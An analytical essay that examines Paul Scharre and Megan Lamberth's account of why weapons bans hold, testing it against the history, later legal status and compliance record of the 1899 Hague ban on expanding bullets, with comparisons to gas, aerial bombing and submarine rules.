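# Paul Scharre on the 1899 expanding-bullet ban as a precedent for autonomous weapons

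## Scharre's explanation of why some weapons bans hold

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, a group of states agreed not to use expanding bullets in wars with one another. These soft-point or hollow-point bullets, also called dum-dums, widen on entering the body and make a larger wound. The agreement, the 1899 Declaration, is an early case of arms control, meaning any agreement or mutual restraint between states that limits the development, possession or use of a weapon.

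Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, counts the 1899 ban on expanding bullets among the successful weapons bans. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, introduced him on its podcast as a former US Army Ranger who served in Iraq and Afghanistan. He later led the Pentagon group that drafted US policy on autonomy in weapons, and he now works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington.

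Scharre writes mainly about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. In *Army of None* (2018), he gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, a drone that can circle over a wide area for two and a half hours searching for enemy radars. When it finds one, it destroys it without human approval.

Scharre came to study old weapons bans through the debate over autonomous weapons. In 2015, a group of AI and robotics researchers called for a ban in an open letter. Others thought the weapons were inevitable, since each military might build them for fear that its rivals would. Mutual restraint is the obvious way to avoid this, and whether states can manage it is partly a historical question. Scharre found evidence for both sides. His table of past attempts at restraint has 43 entries, running from the ancient Hindu Laws of Manu, which forbade poisoned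 arrows, to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. Expanding bullets take up one entry and a few scattered sentences. His argument relies far more on poison gas and the bombing of cities, and would stand without the expanding-bullet case.

### The account in *Army of None*

In the chapter "The Pope and the Crossbow", Scharre suggests that the fate of a ban depends on the weapon's perceived horribleness (how inhumane, indiscriminate or disruptive people consider it), its perceived military utility, and the number of actors who must cooperate. States will readily give up a horrifying weapon that helps them little, but they will keep one that decides battles, however terrible it is. Nuclear weapons are worse than chemical weapons by any measure of suffering, yet nuclear disarmament has stalled while chemical disarmament has largely succeeded. Scharre attributes the difference to military advantage.

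Scharre argues that military utility alone does not decide whether states use a weapon. If it did, armies would almost certainly use poison gas, which disrupts operations and terrorises troops. He puts expanding bullets and blinding lasers in the same class. Both have some military use, but states have generally not thought it important enough to break the prohibitions.

The number of actors matters because a single defector can cause an agreement to collapse. During the Cold War, the two superpowers could reach agreements between themselves, but in the early twentieth century every major power had to agree.

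Scharre argues that reciprocity keeps states to their word once a war has begun. Each side holds back because it expects the enemy to answer a violation in kind. A treaty's more modest contribution is to provide a focal point, the strategist Thomas Schelling's term for a simple, conspicuous line on which adversaries can converge without detailed negotiation. Schelling's example was "no gas". A rule allowing some gas raises questions of how much, where, and against whom, and enemies who can only guess at each other's answers may not get a second chance to agree. "No gas" avoids these questions because there is only one way to comply.

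Complete bans should therefore outlast rules about how to use a weapon, and in Scharre's survey they mostly do. He lists expanding bullets among the complete bans, although the 1899 Declaration forbids only their use in war and does not restrict police or private owners. A ban can hold even if it only appears simple. The treaties on land mines and cluster munitions forbid use "under any circumstances" but exempt various existing weapons through their definitions.

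The motive for a ban also matters. Scharre thinks restraint reinforces itself when a weapon causes unnecessary suffering, because soldiers gain little by using it and invite retaliation if they do. His table lists unnecessary suffering as the motive for the bullet ban, which he marks as "successful in limiting battlefield use". He also notes that expanding bullets turned out not to be particularly terrible, and that Americans buy them for self-defence. These remarks are in some tension, since the ban has lasted even though much of the horror behind it has faded.

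A later chapter, "Are Autonomous Weapons Inevitable?", gives a slightly different list of conditions. Any attempt to restrain autonomous weapons must meet three: a clear focal point, horribleness that outweighs military utility, and enough transparency for states to trust that others are not cheating. The list no longer includes the number of actors, and it adds clarity and transparency, which the earlier chapter discussed alongside its list. Transparency does not have to involve inspectors, and Scharre cites the 1899 Declaration as one of several successful agreements with no verification regime.

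### What Watts and Crootof contributed

Scharre and Megan Lamberth, a former CNAS fellow, set out the account more systematically in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). Their report draws on Scharre's 2020 King's College London thesis and on the work of the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof.

Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, reviewed the record from poison to nuclear weapons and proposed six criteria: effectiveness, novelty, deployment, medical compatibility, disruptiveness and notoriety. As Scharre and Lamberth summarise them, weapons that are effective or already widely deployed resist regulation. Medically compatible weapons, whose wounds military hospitals can treat under their existing procedures, are also harder to ban. Powerful states have often tried to restrict disruptive weapons, those that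 threaten the existing order, though Watts thinks they rarely succeed. Novelty has a mixed record, while notoriety, often the work of campaigners, can help regulation.

Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, looked only at bans, and counted one as successful if states both enacted it and used the weapon less as a result. She found eight traits that help a ban succeed. Four concern the weapon: it causes superfluous injury (harm to a combatant beyond what is needed to put that person out of action), it is inherently indiscriminate, it is ineffective, or other means exist to do the same military job. The other four concern the ban and its backers: clear and narrow wording, earlier regulation, public concern, and enough commitment from states. On ineffectiveness, she quotes M. W. Royse, writing in 1928, who thought the Hague delegates had condemned "inefficient" expanding bullets while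 keeping the high explosive shell. He held that states restrict a weapon roughly in inverse proportion to its effectiveness.

Scharre and Lamberth sorted these considerations into desirability and feasibility. Desirability is how far states think a weapon's horribleness outweighs its military value. A state has to weigh its wish to keep a useful weapon against its wish to deny that weapon to its enemies.

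Feasibility, or whether restraint can work in practice, has four parts. States must be clear about what they are giving up. They must be able to comply, which is harder if obeying the rule puts a crew in danger or if a navigational error can break it. They must be able to verify that others comply, through inspections or their own intelligence services, or because the weapon is too large to hide. Finally, an agreement that needs few states has better prospects than one that needs many.

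The table lines up the three lists. The matches are approximate.

| Consideration | Watts | Crootof | Scharre and Lamberth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness in war | Effectiveness | Ineffectiveness; other means available | Military value |
| Kind of wound | Medical compatibility | Superfluous injury | Perceived horribleness |
| Danger to civilians | None | Indiscriminate nature | Perceived horribleness |
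| Threat to the existing order | Disruptiveness | None | Perceived horribleness |
| Wording of the rule | None | Clear and narrow ban | Clarity |
| Practical ability to obey | None | None | Ability to comply |
| Detecting violations | None | Treated under clarity | Verification |
| Support from states | None | State commitment | Number of states needed |
| Earlier rules | None | Prior regulation | Path dependence |
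| Public campaigns | Notoriety | Public concern | No separate factor |
| Newness and existing use | Novelty; deployment | No separate factor | Discussed under time |

The largest change in the 2022 scheme is its treatment of suffering. Perceived horribleness now makes up half of the desirability calculation. Scharre and Lamberth cite Crootof as saying that weapons that cause superfluous injury are more likely to be banned, but she is more doubtful. She notes that advocates of nearly every modern ban have claimed that the weapon they opposed causes such injury, so the claim does not significantly improve a ban's chances, although injuries that provoke a public reaction may help indirectly. The scheme also drops public campaigns, which were on both earlier lists.

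Scharre and Lamberth also give reciprocity more prominence than either earlier list does. They treat it as part of desirability, since a state may no longer want to hold back once it discovers that its enemy has stopped doing so. This links desirability to verification, because a state cannot respond to a violation it has not noticed.

Path dependence is the tendency of a new ban to succeed because something similar is already banned. It corresponds to Crootof's prior regulation. Ancient prohibitions on poison probably helped the modern ban on chemical weapons, and the 1899 Declaration followed an 1868 ban on exploding bullets. Scharre and Lamberth concede that the process is "not always logical". For instance, the treaty on chemical weapons bars soldiers from using riot control agents on enemy soldiers, though police may use them on a crowd.

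Time can alter both desirability and feasibility. Aircraft became more valuable as the technology improved, for example, and gas acquired a stigma. Delegates who write rules for a new weapon have to guess how it will develop. The delegates at The Hague expected expanding bullets to be a problem and did not foresee that they would become normal in policing and self-defence.

### What counts as success

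Scharre and Lamberth call arms control successful when it restrains states in developing, deploying or using a weapon, or limits how many they produce. By this standard, tacit restraint can succeed without a treaty, while a treaty that everyone signs and nobody obeys is a failure. They treat success as a matter of degree and expect some violations of even the best agreements. One government's violation therefore does not make a ban a failure, and a ban that lasts only a few decades may still have reduced harm.

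This standard is sensible for anyone who cares about results, but it is hard to apply. An army may avoid using a weapon because it is banned, or because the army never much wanted it. The ban restrained the army only in the first case, but both cases look the same in a table of outcomes.

### Military value, law and the fear of reprisal

Scharre and Lamberth call military value the most important influence on desirability, reasoning that states put their own security first. They say Watts and Crootof agree that effectiveness is arguably the most important factor, but in Crootof's case this is an inference. She finds that most failed bans aimed at extremely effective weapons with no substitute, though she says she does not discuss the relative weight of the factors she lists. She calls state commitment the best indicator of success and, much as Scharre does, offers chemical weapons as evidence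 that states can give up something useful.

Scharre and Lamberth argue that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on whether it works. States broke binding treaties in both world wars, while the United States and the Soviet Union held back from anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs without any formal agreement. Scharre and Lamberth still see a use for treaties, because a written text helps states agree on what is prohibited, but they think making the text legally binding adds little.

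The comparison rests on few non-binding cases. Of the 43 entries in Scharre's 2018 table, 36 are legally binding. The other seven include three cases of tacit restraint, all of which he rates as successes. That is roughly what one would expect if historians notice tacit restraint mainly when it works, since governments that silently hoped for restraint and did not get it would leave little evidence of it.

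Fear of reprisal is a better-supported explanation. Scharre points out that in the Second World War Japan used chemical weapons against China, which had none, and Germany murdered millions in gas chambers, but neither used gas against enemies who could retaliate with it. The feared reprisal doesn't have to involve the same weapon. Scharre and Lamberth write that Germany withdrew its sawback bayonet in the First World War after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill any soldier found with one.

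Lamberth and Scharre also draw on evidence from outside the history of weapons bans. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a later version of the scheme, they cite James D. Morrow's study of violations of the laws of war in 48 interstate wars between 1900 and 1991. Morrow found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and that unilateral restraint was rare. He also found that domestic institutions in democracies can make a government somewhat more likely to keep to a treaty after its opponent has broken it. So law has some effect, and fear of reprisal does not fully explain restraint. Lamberth and Scharre acknowledge that "internal norms of appropriateness" can also restrain a state.

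### Criteria drawn from the cases they explain

Scharre, Lamberth, Watts and Crootof all derived their criteria from the history of weapons control, so a good fit with that history is weak evidence that the criteria are right. Crootof acknowledges the difficulty, calling it tempting, "and not inaccurate", to conclude that every ban is one of a kind. The three lists also do not confirm one another as independent studies would. They rest on many of the same cases, the 2022 report builds on the two earlier articles, and Crootof thanks Scharre for his edits and contributions to her article.

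Relying on "perceived" military value also makes the explanation harder to test, because one can say after a ban holds that states saw little value in the weapon, or after it collapses that they saw a great deal. Military value can count as an explanation only if there is evidence of what states thought beforehand, from staff papers or weapons trials. Modest military value, a simple rule, an earlier ban on exploding bullets, and fear of retaliation might each have been enough to make the expanding-bullet ban hold, and a survey of 43 cases cannot separate them.

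Forecasts would be a better test. Crootof judged in 2015 that states were unlikely to agree on a successful ban on autonomous weapons. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, applied his six criteria and thought a specific, widely ratified regulation unlikely in the immediate future. But Scharre and Lamberth themselves describe arms control as "the exception rather than the rule", so a forecaster with no theory would also have predicted failure.

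## The 1899 ban on expanding bullets and how far states have kept it

### A bullet for colonial war

By the 1890s the major European armies fired small rifle bullets with a lead core inside a hard metal jacket. The jacket kept the bullet in shape, so it could travel some distance through a body before turning sideways, and it often exited with energy left. Expanding bullets lack this protection at the tip. A soft-point bullet's jacket stops short of the nose, leaving bare lead that flattens on impact. A hollow-point bullet has a cavity in the nose that collapses and pushes the metal outwards. Either type can expand to twice its original width, which slows it down and makes it release its energy early, causing a larger wound.

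The effect was not new, since older bullets were plain soft lead and tended to spread when they hit someone. *Old Laws, New Bullets* (Trobec, 2026), a study for Finabel, an organisation of European army commanders, traces the jacket to the arrival of smokeless powder, which put bullets under forces that soft lead could not withstand. The historian Maartje Abbenhuis explains in *Bullets That Do Not Kill* (2026) that the jacketed bullets made smaller and cleaner wounds than the large "man-stopping" bullets before them, and so gained a reputation as "humanitarian".

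During the Chitral expedition of 1895, on the north-western frontier of India, British officers found that the jacketed .303-inch bullet from their new Lee-Metford rifle often failed to stop a charging man at close range, which they considered a defect. The *British Medical Journal* reported the case of a tribesman who was hit by six of these bullets and recovered in hospital.

Captain Neville Bertie-Clay, who ran the arsenal at Dum Dum near Calcutta, produced a remedy in 1896 by shortening the bullet's jacket to leave the lead tip bare. In public trials that year, his bullet stopped targets better than the standard Mark II. But the jacket was also open at the base, so it could stay behind in the barrel when the lead core flew out. British factories later developed hollow-point versions with a closed base, which people also called dum-dums.

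British troops used expanding bullets on the Indian frontier and in Sudan. At the Battle of Omdurman in 1898, some had the new hollow-point Mark IV. Soldiers who had only the standard bullet began removing the top of the jacket to get the same effect.

Whether the expanding .303 bullet made war crueller depends on which earlier bullet it is compared with. It made worse wounds than the jacketed bullet it replaced, but probably less severe ones than the heavy lead bullet of the Martini-Henry, the rifle British soldiers carried before the Lee-Metford. No treaty had forbidden the Martini-Henry's bullet.

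### From St Petersburg to The Hague

The delegates who met at The Hague in 1899 already had a model in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states renounced explosive and incendiary projectiles weighing less than 400 grams in wars among themselves. Russia had developed a bullet in 1863 that exploded on hard targets such as ammunition wagons, and in 1867 it produced a version that would also explode in a human body. Tsar Alexander II then called for an international rule. The 400-gram limit was an arbitrary line between rifle and artillery ammunition. Britain and France resisted anything broader, and the British argued it would be unwise to regulate weapons whose future development nobody could foresee.

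The preamble turned out to matter more than the rule, because the later prohibition of superfluous injury grew out of it. It stated that the only legitimate object of war is to weaken the enemy's military forces, that disabling men is enough for this purpose, and that weapons which "uselessly aggravate" the sufferings of disabled men exceed it.

Sweden tried to apply the principle to expanding bullets in 1874, at a conference in Brussels. Its delegates argued that soft lead bullets made wounds much like those of exploding ones. The proposal failed because changing to harder bullets would have been too expensive. Trobec argues that jacketed bullets later made a ban possible. Armies had adopted them by 1899 for reasons unrelated to the wounds that bullets caused.

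Tsar Nicholas II called the 1899 conference to limit armaments. Expanding bullets were not on his programme, but the Swiss and Dutch delegations raised them. *Humanitarian bullets and man-killers* (Abbenhuis, Bogdan and Wordsworth, 2022) attributes the ban largely to "a media spectacle" about the wounds that British dum-dums inflicted in colonial wars. Some of the medical evidence came from Paul von Bruns, a professor at Tübingen who had fired expanding bullets into animal carcasses. After he published his results, the surgeon Friedrich von Esmarch appealed to the delegates for a ban.

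General den Beer Poortugael of the Netherlands told the conference that dum-dum bullets caused incurable wounds and that ordinary small-calibre bullets were enough to stop an attack. Colonel Gilinsky of Russia said two wars had already shown how cruel the wounds were.

Sir John Ardagh, the British delegate, disputed the evidence, saying that the bullet von Bruns had fired was quite different in construction from the British one. The Scottish surgeon Alexander Ogston made the same complaint in print and identified the test bullets as soft-nosed Mausers made in Germany. Captain William Crozier, for the United States, added that nobody had tried to show that the dum-dum was needlessly cruel.

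Ardagh also argued that expanding bullets were necessary. He told the delegates that a "civilised" soldier who knows he is wounded lies down and waits for the stretcher, while a "fanatical barbarian" keeps coming and may cut off your head. His remarks caused general consternation. Arthur Raffalovich, another Russian delegate, replied that such ideas went against the humanitarian spirit of the age.

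The complaint about von Bruns was fair, but it did not show that the British bullet was mild. In 1901 Cuthbert Wallace wrote that wounds from expanding bullets always involved broken bone, often with a large cavity behind an unremarkable entry hole. The argument from necessity was harder to answer. If a man keeps charging after an ordinary bullet has gone through him, the extra injury from an expanding bullet serves a military purpose and is not obviously superfluous. British doctors added that a dum-dum tended to stay in the first man it hit, while a jacketed bullet might go on to wound two or three more.

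The conference adopted the ban by 22 votes to 2, with Britain and the United States against. Ardagh opposed the rule but said he wholly approved of the principles behind it. The parties agreed not to use "bullets which expand or flatten easily in the human body", such as those whose hard jacket "does not entirely cover the core" or "is pierced with incisions". The description of the jacket closely fits the bullet from Dum Dum.

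### The wars it left out

The 1899 Declaration binds its parties only in a war between two or more of them, and it stops binding them once a state outside the agreement joins either side. The St Petersburg Declaration had a similar limit. In *'Explosive Missals'*, Keefer (2014) disputes the traditional view of both declarations as humanitarian agreements. He argues that governments deliberately used such reciprocity clauses to control who benefited from the terms they negotiated.

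The Mahdists in Sudan and the peoples of the Afghan frontier were not parties to the ban. Britain could therefore have signed in 1899 and, under the text, still used dum-dums in the campaigns that had caused the outcry. Some of the ban's supporters were content with this. Von Esmarch wrote in his appeal that such bullets were "perhaps, excusable" against "fanatical barbarians", and that he wanted to keep them out of European wars.

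Two British doctors, J. B. Hamilton and Arthur Barker, pointed to a practical reason for Britain's refusal to sign. An army that followed the rule only in European wars would need one kind of ammunition for Europeans and another for everyone else, which they thought absurd. They also saw no moral case for the distinction, since a bullet that was allowable against black men could not be wrong against white men.

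British practice changed before Britain's legal obligations did. Britain was not bound by the Declaration when the Boer War began in South Africa later in 1899, but it went back to jacketed bullets for the war and used up its leftover expanding ones in target practice. By the time it joined the Declaration in August 1907, it had given up all plans to use expanding bullets in combat. Its military advisers had recommended signing only if everyone else accepted the ban, because they feared facing an enemy whose bullets had better stopping power.

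In *Against the laws of humanity*, Chas concludes that the stigma against expanding bullets soon extended beyond what the ban's text covered. After 1899, no "civilised" state could use the bullets without rebuke, even in a colony. Colonial use did not necessarily end, but Chas notes that Britain had to manage its propaganda carefully whenever it used expanding ammunition after 1899, in imperial settings or elsewhere.

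In the First World War each side accused the other of using dum-dums. A German postcard from about 1916 shows French examples and calls the dum-dum "infamous". Such accusations are poor evidence of what soldiers fired, but they show that governments expected the public to find the bullets shameful. Under its own terms, the Declaration stopped binding the belligerents no later than April 1917, when the United States, which had never joined it, entered the war. The treaty therefore did not require any restraint that armies showed after that date.

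At least one clear atrocity involving expanding bullets occurred during the Second World War, when Germans at Zhitomir killed Soviet prisoners in August 1941 in an experiment with captured ammunition. Accusations continued long after the war. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Weapons of a Nature to Cause Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering* records Yugoslavia's 1991 protest at Slovenia's alleged use of "soft-nosed bullets".

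### Later law and the American dissent

Lawyers have since tried to close the gap left by the reciprocity clause. Rule 77 of the ICRC's study of customary international law repeats the 1899 wording. Customary rules bind all states because states generally follow them as law. In *Expanding Bullets (Rule 77)*, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012) argue that state practice has made the prohibition binding in civil wars as well as international ones. On this view, the ban applies regardless of who signed in 1899 or whether the enemy is a state.

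The Rome Statute of 1998, which set up the International Criminal Court, copied the Declaration's language and made it a war crime to use expanding bullets in an international conflict. In 2010 the court's member states adopted an amendment that extended the crime to civil wars. Britain, Canada and Australia all prohibit the bullets in their military manuals. Britain and Australia cite unnecessary suffering, while Canada calls the bullets indiscriminate. Canada's reason is odd, because expanding bullets are less likely than ordinary ones to hit a second person.

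The United States rejects the rule. In its *Law of War Manual*, published in June 2015 and updated in July 2023, the Defense Department maintains that the law of war prohibits expanding bullets only if they are "calculated to cause superfluous injury", a test that applies to every weapon. The department reviewed the question with the State Department in 2013 and concluded that the 1899 ban was not customary law. It reads the Rome Statute as covering only expanding bullets that also fail the general test. A footnote quotes Crozier's 1899 complaint that the conference had condemned the bullet without evidence.

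A contributor to Just Security, a website on national security law, noted in 2015 that the department had previously taken no official position on using the bullets in combat, except in counterterrorism. The same contributor had argued in 2010 that the ban was "ill-conceived and misunderstood from its inception".

The two positions differ over what makes a wound superfluous. The ICRC condemns any bullet that expands easily. The Defense Department would condemn one only if its design were shown to add injury for no purpose, and it cites the wide use of expanding bullets by police as evidence that states do not find them inherently inhumane. Scharre and Lamberth share the department's view of superfluous wounds but do not endorse its view of customary law. They accept that expanding bullets do more damage but argue that it is not superfluous, because it serves to stop the target. Under that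 reading, very few expanding bullets would be illegal, because makers design nearly all of them to stop someone.

According to the manual, American forces have acted on this view by using expanding bullets in counterterrorism and hostage rescue operations, some of which took place during armed conflicts. Finabel (2026), in the first part of Trobec's study, reports that some states and scholars now accept an exception for armed forces in "police like" operations.

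### How well the ban has worked

Scharre and Lamberth keep the judgment in Scharre's 2018 table that the ban was "successful in limiting battlefield use", and they write that militaries have generally abided by it. They support this with a 2003 article in the *International Review of the Red Cross* by Robin Coupland and Dominique Loye, whose title describes the Declaration as "a treaty effective for more than 100 years".

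In *When is a bullet too deadly to use?*, a Cambridge University Press blog post about her book *The Dum-Dum Bullet*, Abbenhuis (2026) writes that expanding ammunition "became commonplace" after the 1899 Hague conference. Hunters and police adopted it, and most pistols fired it. "Dum-dum" became a label for condemning an enemy or a criminal, and she calls the weapon itself "as ubiquitous as it was lethal".

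Most of this is compatible with the CNAS verdict. Hunting and policing fall outside the Declaration, so the use of expanding bullets there does not count against that verdict. But Abbenhuis does show that the ban did not make the technology disappear. Expanding bullets stayed in production and on sale, and any army could have obtained them.

Pistols are a harder case because soldiers carry them too. If most pistols fired expanding ammunition, some of it may well have reached the battlefield. But neither Abbenhuis's post nor Scharre and Lamberth's paper gives figures for military use. The claim that armies have largely complied rests on military manuals, the standard issue of jacketed rifle bullets, and the rarity of confirmed violations. This evidence is reasonable for rifles in regular armies but much weaker for sidearms, irregular forces or special operations.

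The definition of an expanding bullet is also open to some argument. Snipers use "open-tip" bullets, which have a small opening at the nose to improve accuracy at long range. Scharre and Lamberth say these differ from expanding bullets because they aren't designed to expand. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on the maker's purpose, while the 1899 text covers bullets that expand easily, such as those with an incompletely covered core.

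It is also unclear how much the ban contributed to this restraint. The Defense Department lists technical and military reasons for the limited use of expanding bullets, including safety and the risk of weapon malfunction. Some armies may therefore have kept jacketed bullets for their reliability rather than to obey the law. Britain's conduct in the Boer War is better evidence that the ban had an effect, because Britain had recently called expanding bullets indispensable but went to war without them. However, the Boers were white, and Britain had always argued for using the bullets against other opponents.

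The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 has failed more seriously than the 1899 ban. As aircraft and armoured vehicles appeared, armies wanted small explosive rounds to use against them, and these spread widely after the two world wars. Trobec found many explosive projectiles under 400 grams in a current manufacturer's handbook, some intended for use against people. Other states mostly did not protest. Lawyers now generally take the 1868 rule to cover only bullets meant to explode in a human body, and Scharre and Lamberth rate it "superseded by technology, but adhered to in spirit". No comparable change has affected the 1899 ban. The American exceptions are narrow, and most other states still treat the ban as fully binding.

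The Declaration's stated purpose was to limit suffering, but limiting the use of one kind of bullet does not necessarily do that. Ogston argued at the time that a bullet's speed and weight did most of the damage, and that all modern rifle bullets were so cruel that it hardly mattered whether one broke up a little more than another. In 1914 W. F. Stevenson, who had earlier described the terrible wounds that dum-dums made, observed that Germany's new pointed bullet tended to tumble inside the body and cause grievous wounds. That bullet had a full jacket and complied with the Declaration. Soldiers in the First World War were largely spared expanding bullets, but it is much less certain that they suffered lighter wounds.

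## Why the bullet ban held when other bans of its time failed

In 1899, delegates at The Hague banned three new technologies: projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas, projectiles and explosives dropped from balloons, and expanding bullets. Scharre and Lamberth point out that only expanding bullets stayed off the battlefield. Early in the First World War, a German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège and killed nine civilians. By the end of the war, armies had fired 66 million gas shells.

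The three bans started with unequal chances of lasting. The delegates limited the balloon ban to five years because they expected more accurate airships to arrive soon. The second Hague conference renewed it in 1907, but France, Germany and Italy opposed the renewal, which was never generally ratified and did not bind Germany in 1914. German airship crews arguably broke a separate 1907 rule, which prohibited bombarding undefended towns.

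The gas declaration is the closer comparison because it came out of the same conference as the bullet declaration and had the same legal form. Britain joined both on 30 August 1907, and the UK Government's *Accession of the United Kingdom to the Declarations Signed at The Hague* (1907), a paper laid before Parliament, covers them together. Eight years later, British troops released chlorine at the Battle of Loos. The declarations' legal standing therefore cannot explain why only the bullet ban held.

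### The puzzle of an effective bullet

Scharre and Lamberth call the ban "strange" because police, hunters and people who keep a gun for self-defence prefer expanding bullets. These bullets are better at stopping the person they hit and less likely to pass through and injure someone behind. The extra injury therefore has a purpose, which makes it harder to explain why this ban held when others failed, because it fits poorly with the usual pattern, in which states give up a weapon that causes a great deal of suffering for little advantage.

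Scharre and Lamberth point to path dependence to explain why the ban held. They write that many states forswear expanding bullets because of the 1899 Declaration, which built on the 1868 St Petersburg ban on exploding bullets. The delegates made this connection in the opening of the 1899 text, published as the International Peace Conference's *Declaration on the Use of Bullets Which Expand or Flatten Easily*, where the signatories say they were "inspired by the sentiments" of the St Petersburg declaration.

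But path dependence explains only part of why the bullet ban held. The delegates also invoked the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration in the preambles to the gas and balloon declarations, and neither of those held. The gas ban had an older precedent as well, in the ancient rules against poison. Sweden's 1874 proposal failed even though the 1868 ban was already in force. An earlier ban can put a similar weapon on the agenda and supply the wording for a new rule, but earlier bans did not determine which of the 1899 rules armies would obey.

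Police preferences are also a poor guide to how useful a bullet is to an army. A police officer usually fires at close range and has to worry about bystanders, so a bullet that stays in the first body is safer. On a battlefield, the people behind the target are often enemy soldiers too. The British doctors who praised the dum-dum for stopping in the first man thought this made it more humane, but a general might well have counted it as a drawback.

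Stopping a man instantly matters most when he is a few steps away. Britain complained after Chitral that its bullets failed to do this, but it mattered less to European infantry who expected to shoot at each other from hundreds of metres. According to Trobec, people in 1899 thought a jacketed bullet was enough to put an enemy out of action. The ban may therefore fit the usual pattern better than Scharre and Lamberth allow. Expanding bullets are very useful to the police, but they probably add little for an army that already has jacketed ones.

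### Testing the criteria on the bullet

Scharre and Lamberth give expanding bullets three paragraphs in their case studies, compared with about six pages for air attack. In those paragraphs they explain how the bullets work, why the ban is odd and how far states obey it, but they do not apply the criteria to the bullets one by one.

The 1899 rule is clear, since anyone holding a cartridge can usually tell whether it fits the Declaration's description. Scharre and Lamberth do not make this point, and their list of complete bans that succeeded because they were clear includes exploding bullets but not expanding ones. The gas declaration, by contrast, covered only projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread gas, so gas released from any other container fell outside it.

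Coupland and Loye (2003), in *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets*, describe the Declaration as a prohibition based on technical specifications. Scharre and Lamberth advise that bans on emerging weapons should focus on what a weapon is meant to do, since technical details go out of date. The 1899 ban fits awkwardly with this advice because its details have lasted. This may be partly because they serve only as examples, while the general wording about easy expansion also covers other designs.

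Compliance is also easy. A government decides which bullets to make and issue, so soldiers given jacketed cartridges don't have to show restraint in the middle of a fight. A soldier can still cut the tip off a bullet, as British troops did in Sudan, but he has to do it deliberately. Scharre and Lamberth make a similar argument about gas, which leaders could keep in central stores, whereas junior commanders and crews made many of the decisions about bombing.

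The horror people felt at expanding bullets explains why states adopted the ban better than it explains why they kept it, since much of that horror has faded. Scharre and Lamberth observe that new ways of injuring people tend to seem more horrible. Earlier bullets had also expanded, but jacketed bullets had changed what people regarded as a normal wound, so by 1899 an expanding bullet looked like a deliberate step backwards.

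Scharre and Lamberth's general argument relies heavily on reciprocity, but their case study offers no evidence for it. They describe no government that kept expanding bullets in reserve as a threat, and no commander who held back because the enemy might respond in kind. The available evidence suggests that reciprocity mattered little. If only fear of retaliation had held armies back, accusations of dum-dum use in the First World War should have led to open use, as rumours helped to do with gas. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that mistaken American newspaper reports of a French gas shell may have pushed Germany to develop its own gas.

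No such race followed with bullets. Coupland and Loye wrote in 2003 that, to their knowledge, nobody had proved any of the alleged violations. That is hard to reconcile with the killing of Soviet prisoners at Zhitomir in 1941, but those killings did not lead the two sides to use expanding bullets against each other at the front. Perhaps an army that suspects its enemy of using expanding bullets has little reason to do the same, because they offer so little advantage.

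As Scharre and Lamberth note, the ban has no formal verification, so states must rely on what they can observe themselves. Captured ammunition is the obvious evidence. Wounds are less reliable because, as Coupland and Loye explain, bullets that comply with the strict wording of the Declaration can still cause very large wounds. A surgeon could easily have blamed such a wound on a dum-dum, which may explain some of the wartime accusations.

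The ban needed the cooperation of many states, which should have made it harder to maintain. Every army has rifles, and Scharre and Lamberth expect widely available weapons to be harder to control. Membership proved durable, and *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of bullets*, in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, lists Austria as a party by succession from 12 November 1918, when Austria-Hungary was falling apart. But Britain stayed out for eight years and the United States never joined. The ban survived the absence of a great power, which suggests that the number of states needed matters mainly when one defector can gain enough to force the others to follow.

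### Gas, bombing, submarines and lasers

The first gas attacks of the First World War failed. French troops threw tear gas grenades in August 1914, and the gas drifted away. Germany fired 3,000 projectiles filled with an irritant at Neuve-Chapelle that October and 18,000 tear gas shells at Bolimów in January 1915, where the gas liquefied in the cold. On 22 April 1915, German soldiers at Ypres opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry it towards the French lines. The gas killed or injured 6,000 French troops. When Britain and France protested, Germany replied that the 1899 declaration banned only gas delivered by projectile.

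This loophole probably did not cause the failure. As Scharre and Lamberth note, Germany had already fired gas projectiles twice, and both sides later turned to gas shells without pretending to obey the rule. They think uncertainty mattered more. By the spring of 1915 every army wanted a way out of the stalemate, and nobody yet knew whether gas would provide one.

By 1939 governments knew that gas had limited effect on soldiers with protective equipment. In the First World War it had killed about 90,000 people, less than one per cent of the dead, and few of the soldiers who had such equipment. All the major powers entered the Second World War with stocks of chemical weapons, but they did not use them on the battlefield against enemies who could retaliate. British planners thought explosive bombs would work better than gas against German troops landing on the beaches. They reserved gas for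 ports in enemy hands, where the dockworkers would have no protection.

Restraint over bombing cities was brief. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany accepted President Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians. Germany bombed Warsaw anyway, arguing that the city was defended, but Hitler ordered his air force not to start an air war with Britain. On 24 August 1940 several German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the Blitz followed.

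Scharre and Lamberth blame the form of the rule on bombing, which still allowed attacks on military targets. Many of those targets were in cities, and the bombs of the time were too inaccurate to reliably hit them without also hitting the city around them, so a navigational error could look like a decision to escalate. A similar accident with expanding bullets is hard to imagine, since an army would first have to manufacture them and hand them out.

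Submarines posed a different problem because maritime law had been written with surface ships in mind. It required a warship to warn a merchant vessel and provide for its crew before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its only protection, and it had no room for the merchant crew. Britain made compliance still harder by arming its merchant ships and telling them to ram submarines. German captains mostly followed the rules at first, but in January 1917 Germany declared unrestricted submarine warfare against Britain. In 1941 the US Navy ordered the same against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

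Scharre and Lamberth suggest that complete bans on submarines and military aircraft might have worked where rules about their use failed. But in 1899 delegates voted down a Russian proposal to ban submarines, and France and others rejected a British one at the Washington conference of 1921–22. These refusals weaken the argument that simple bans succeed because they are simple. States may agree to a simple ban mainly when they can do without the weapon, in which case the ban's simplicity is partly a result of the weapon's low military value.

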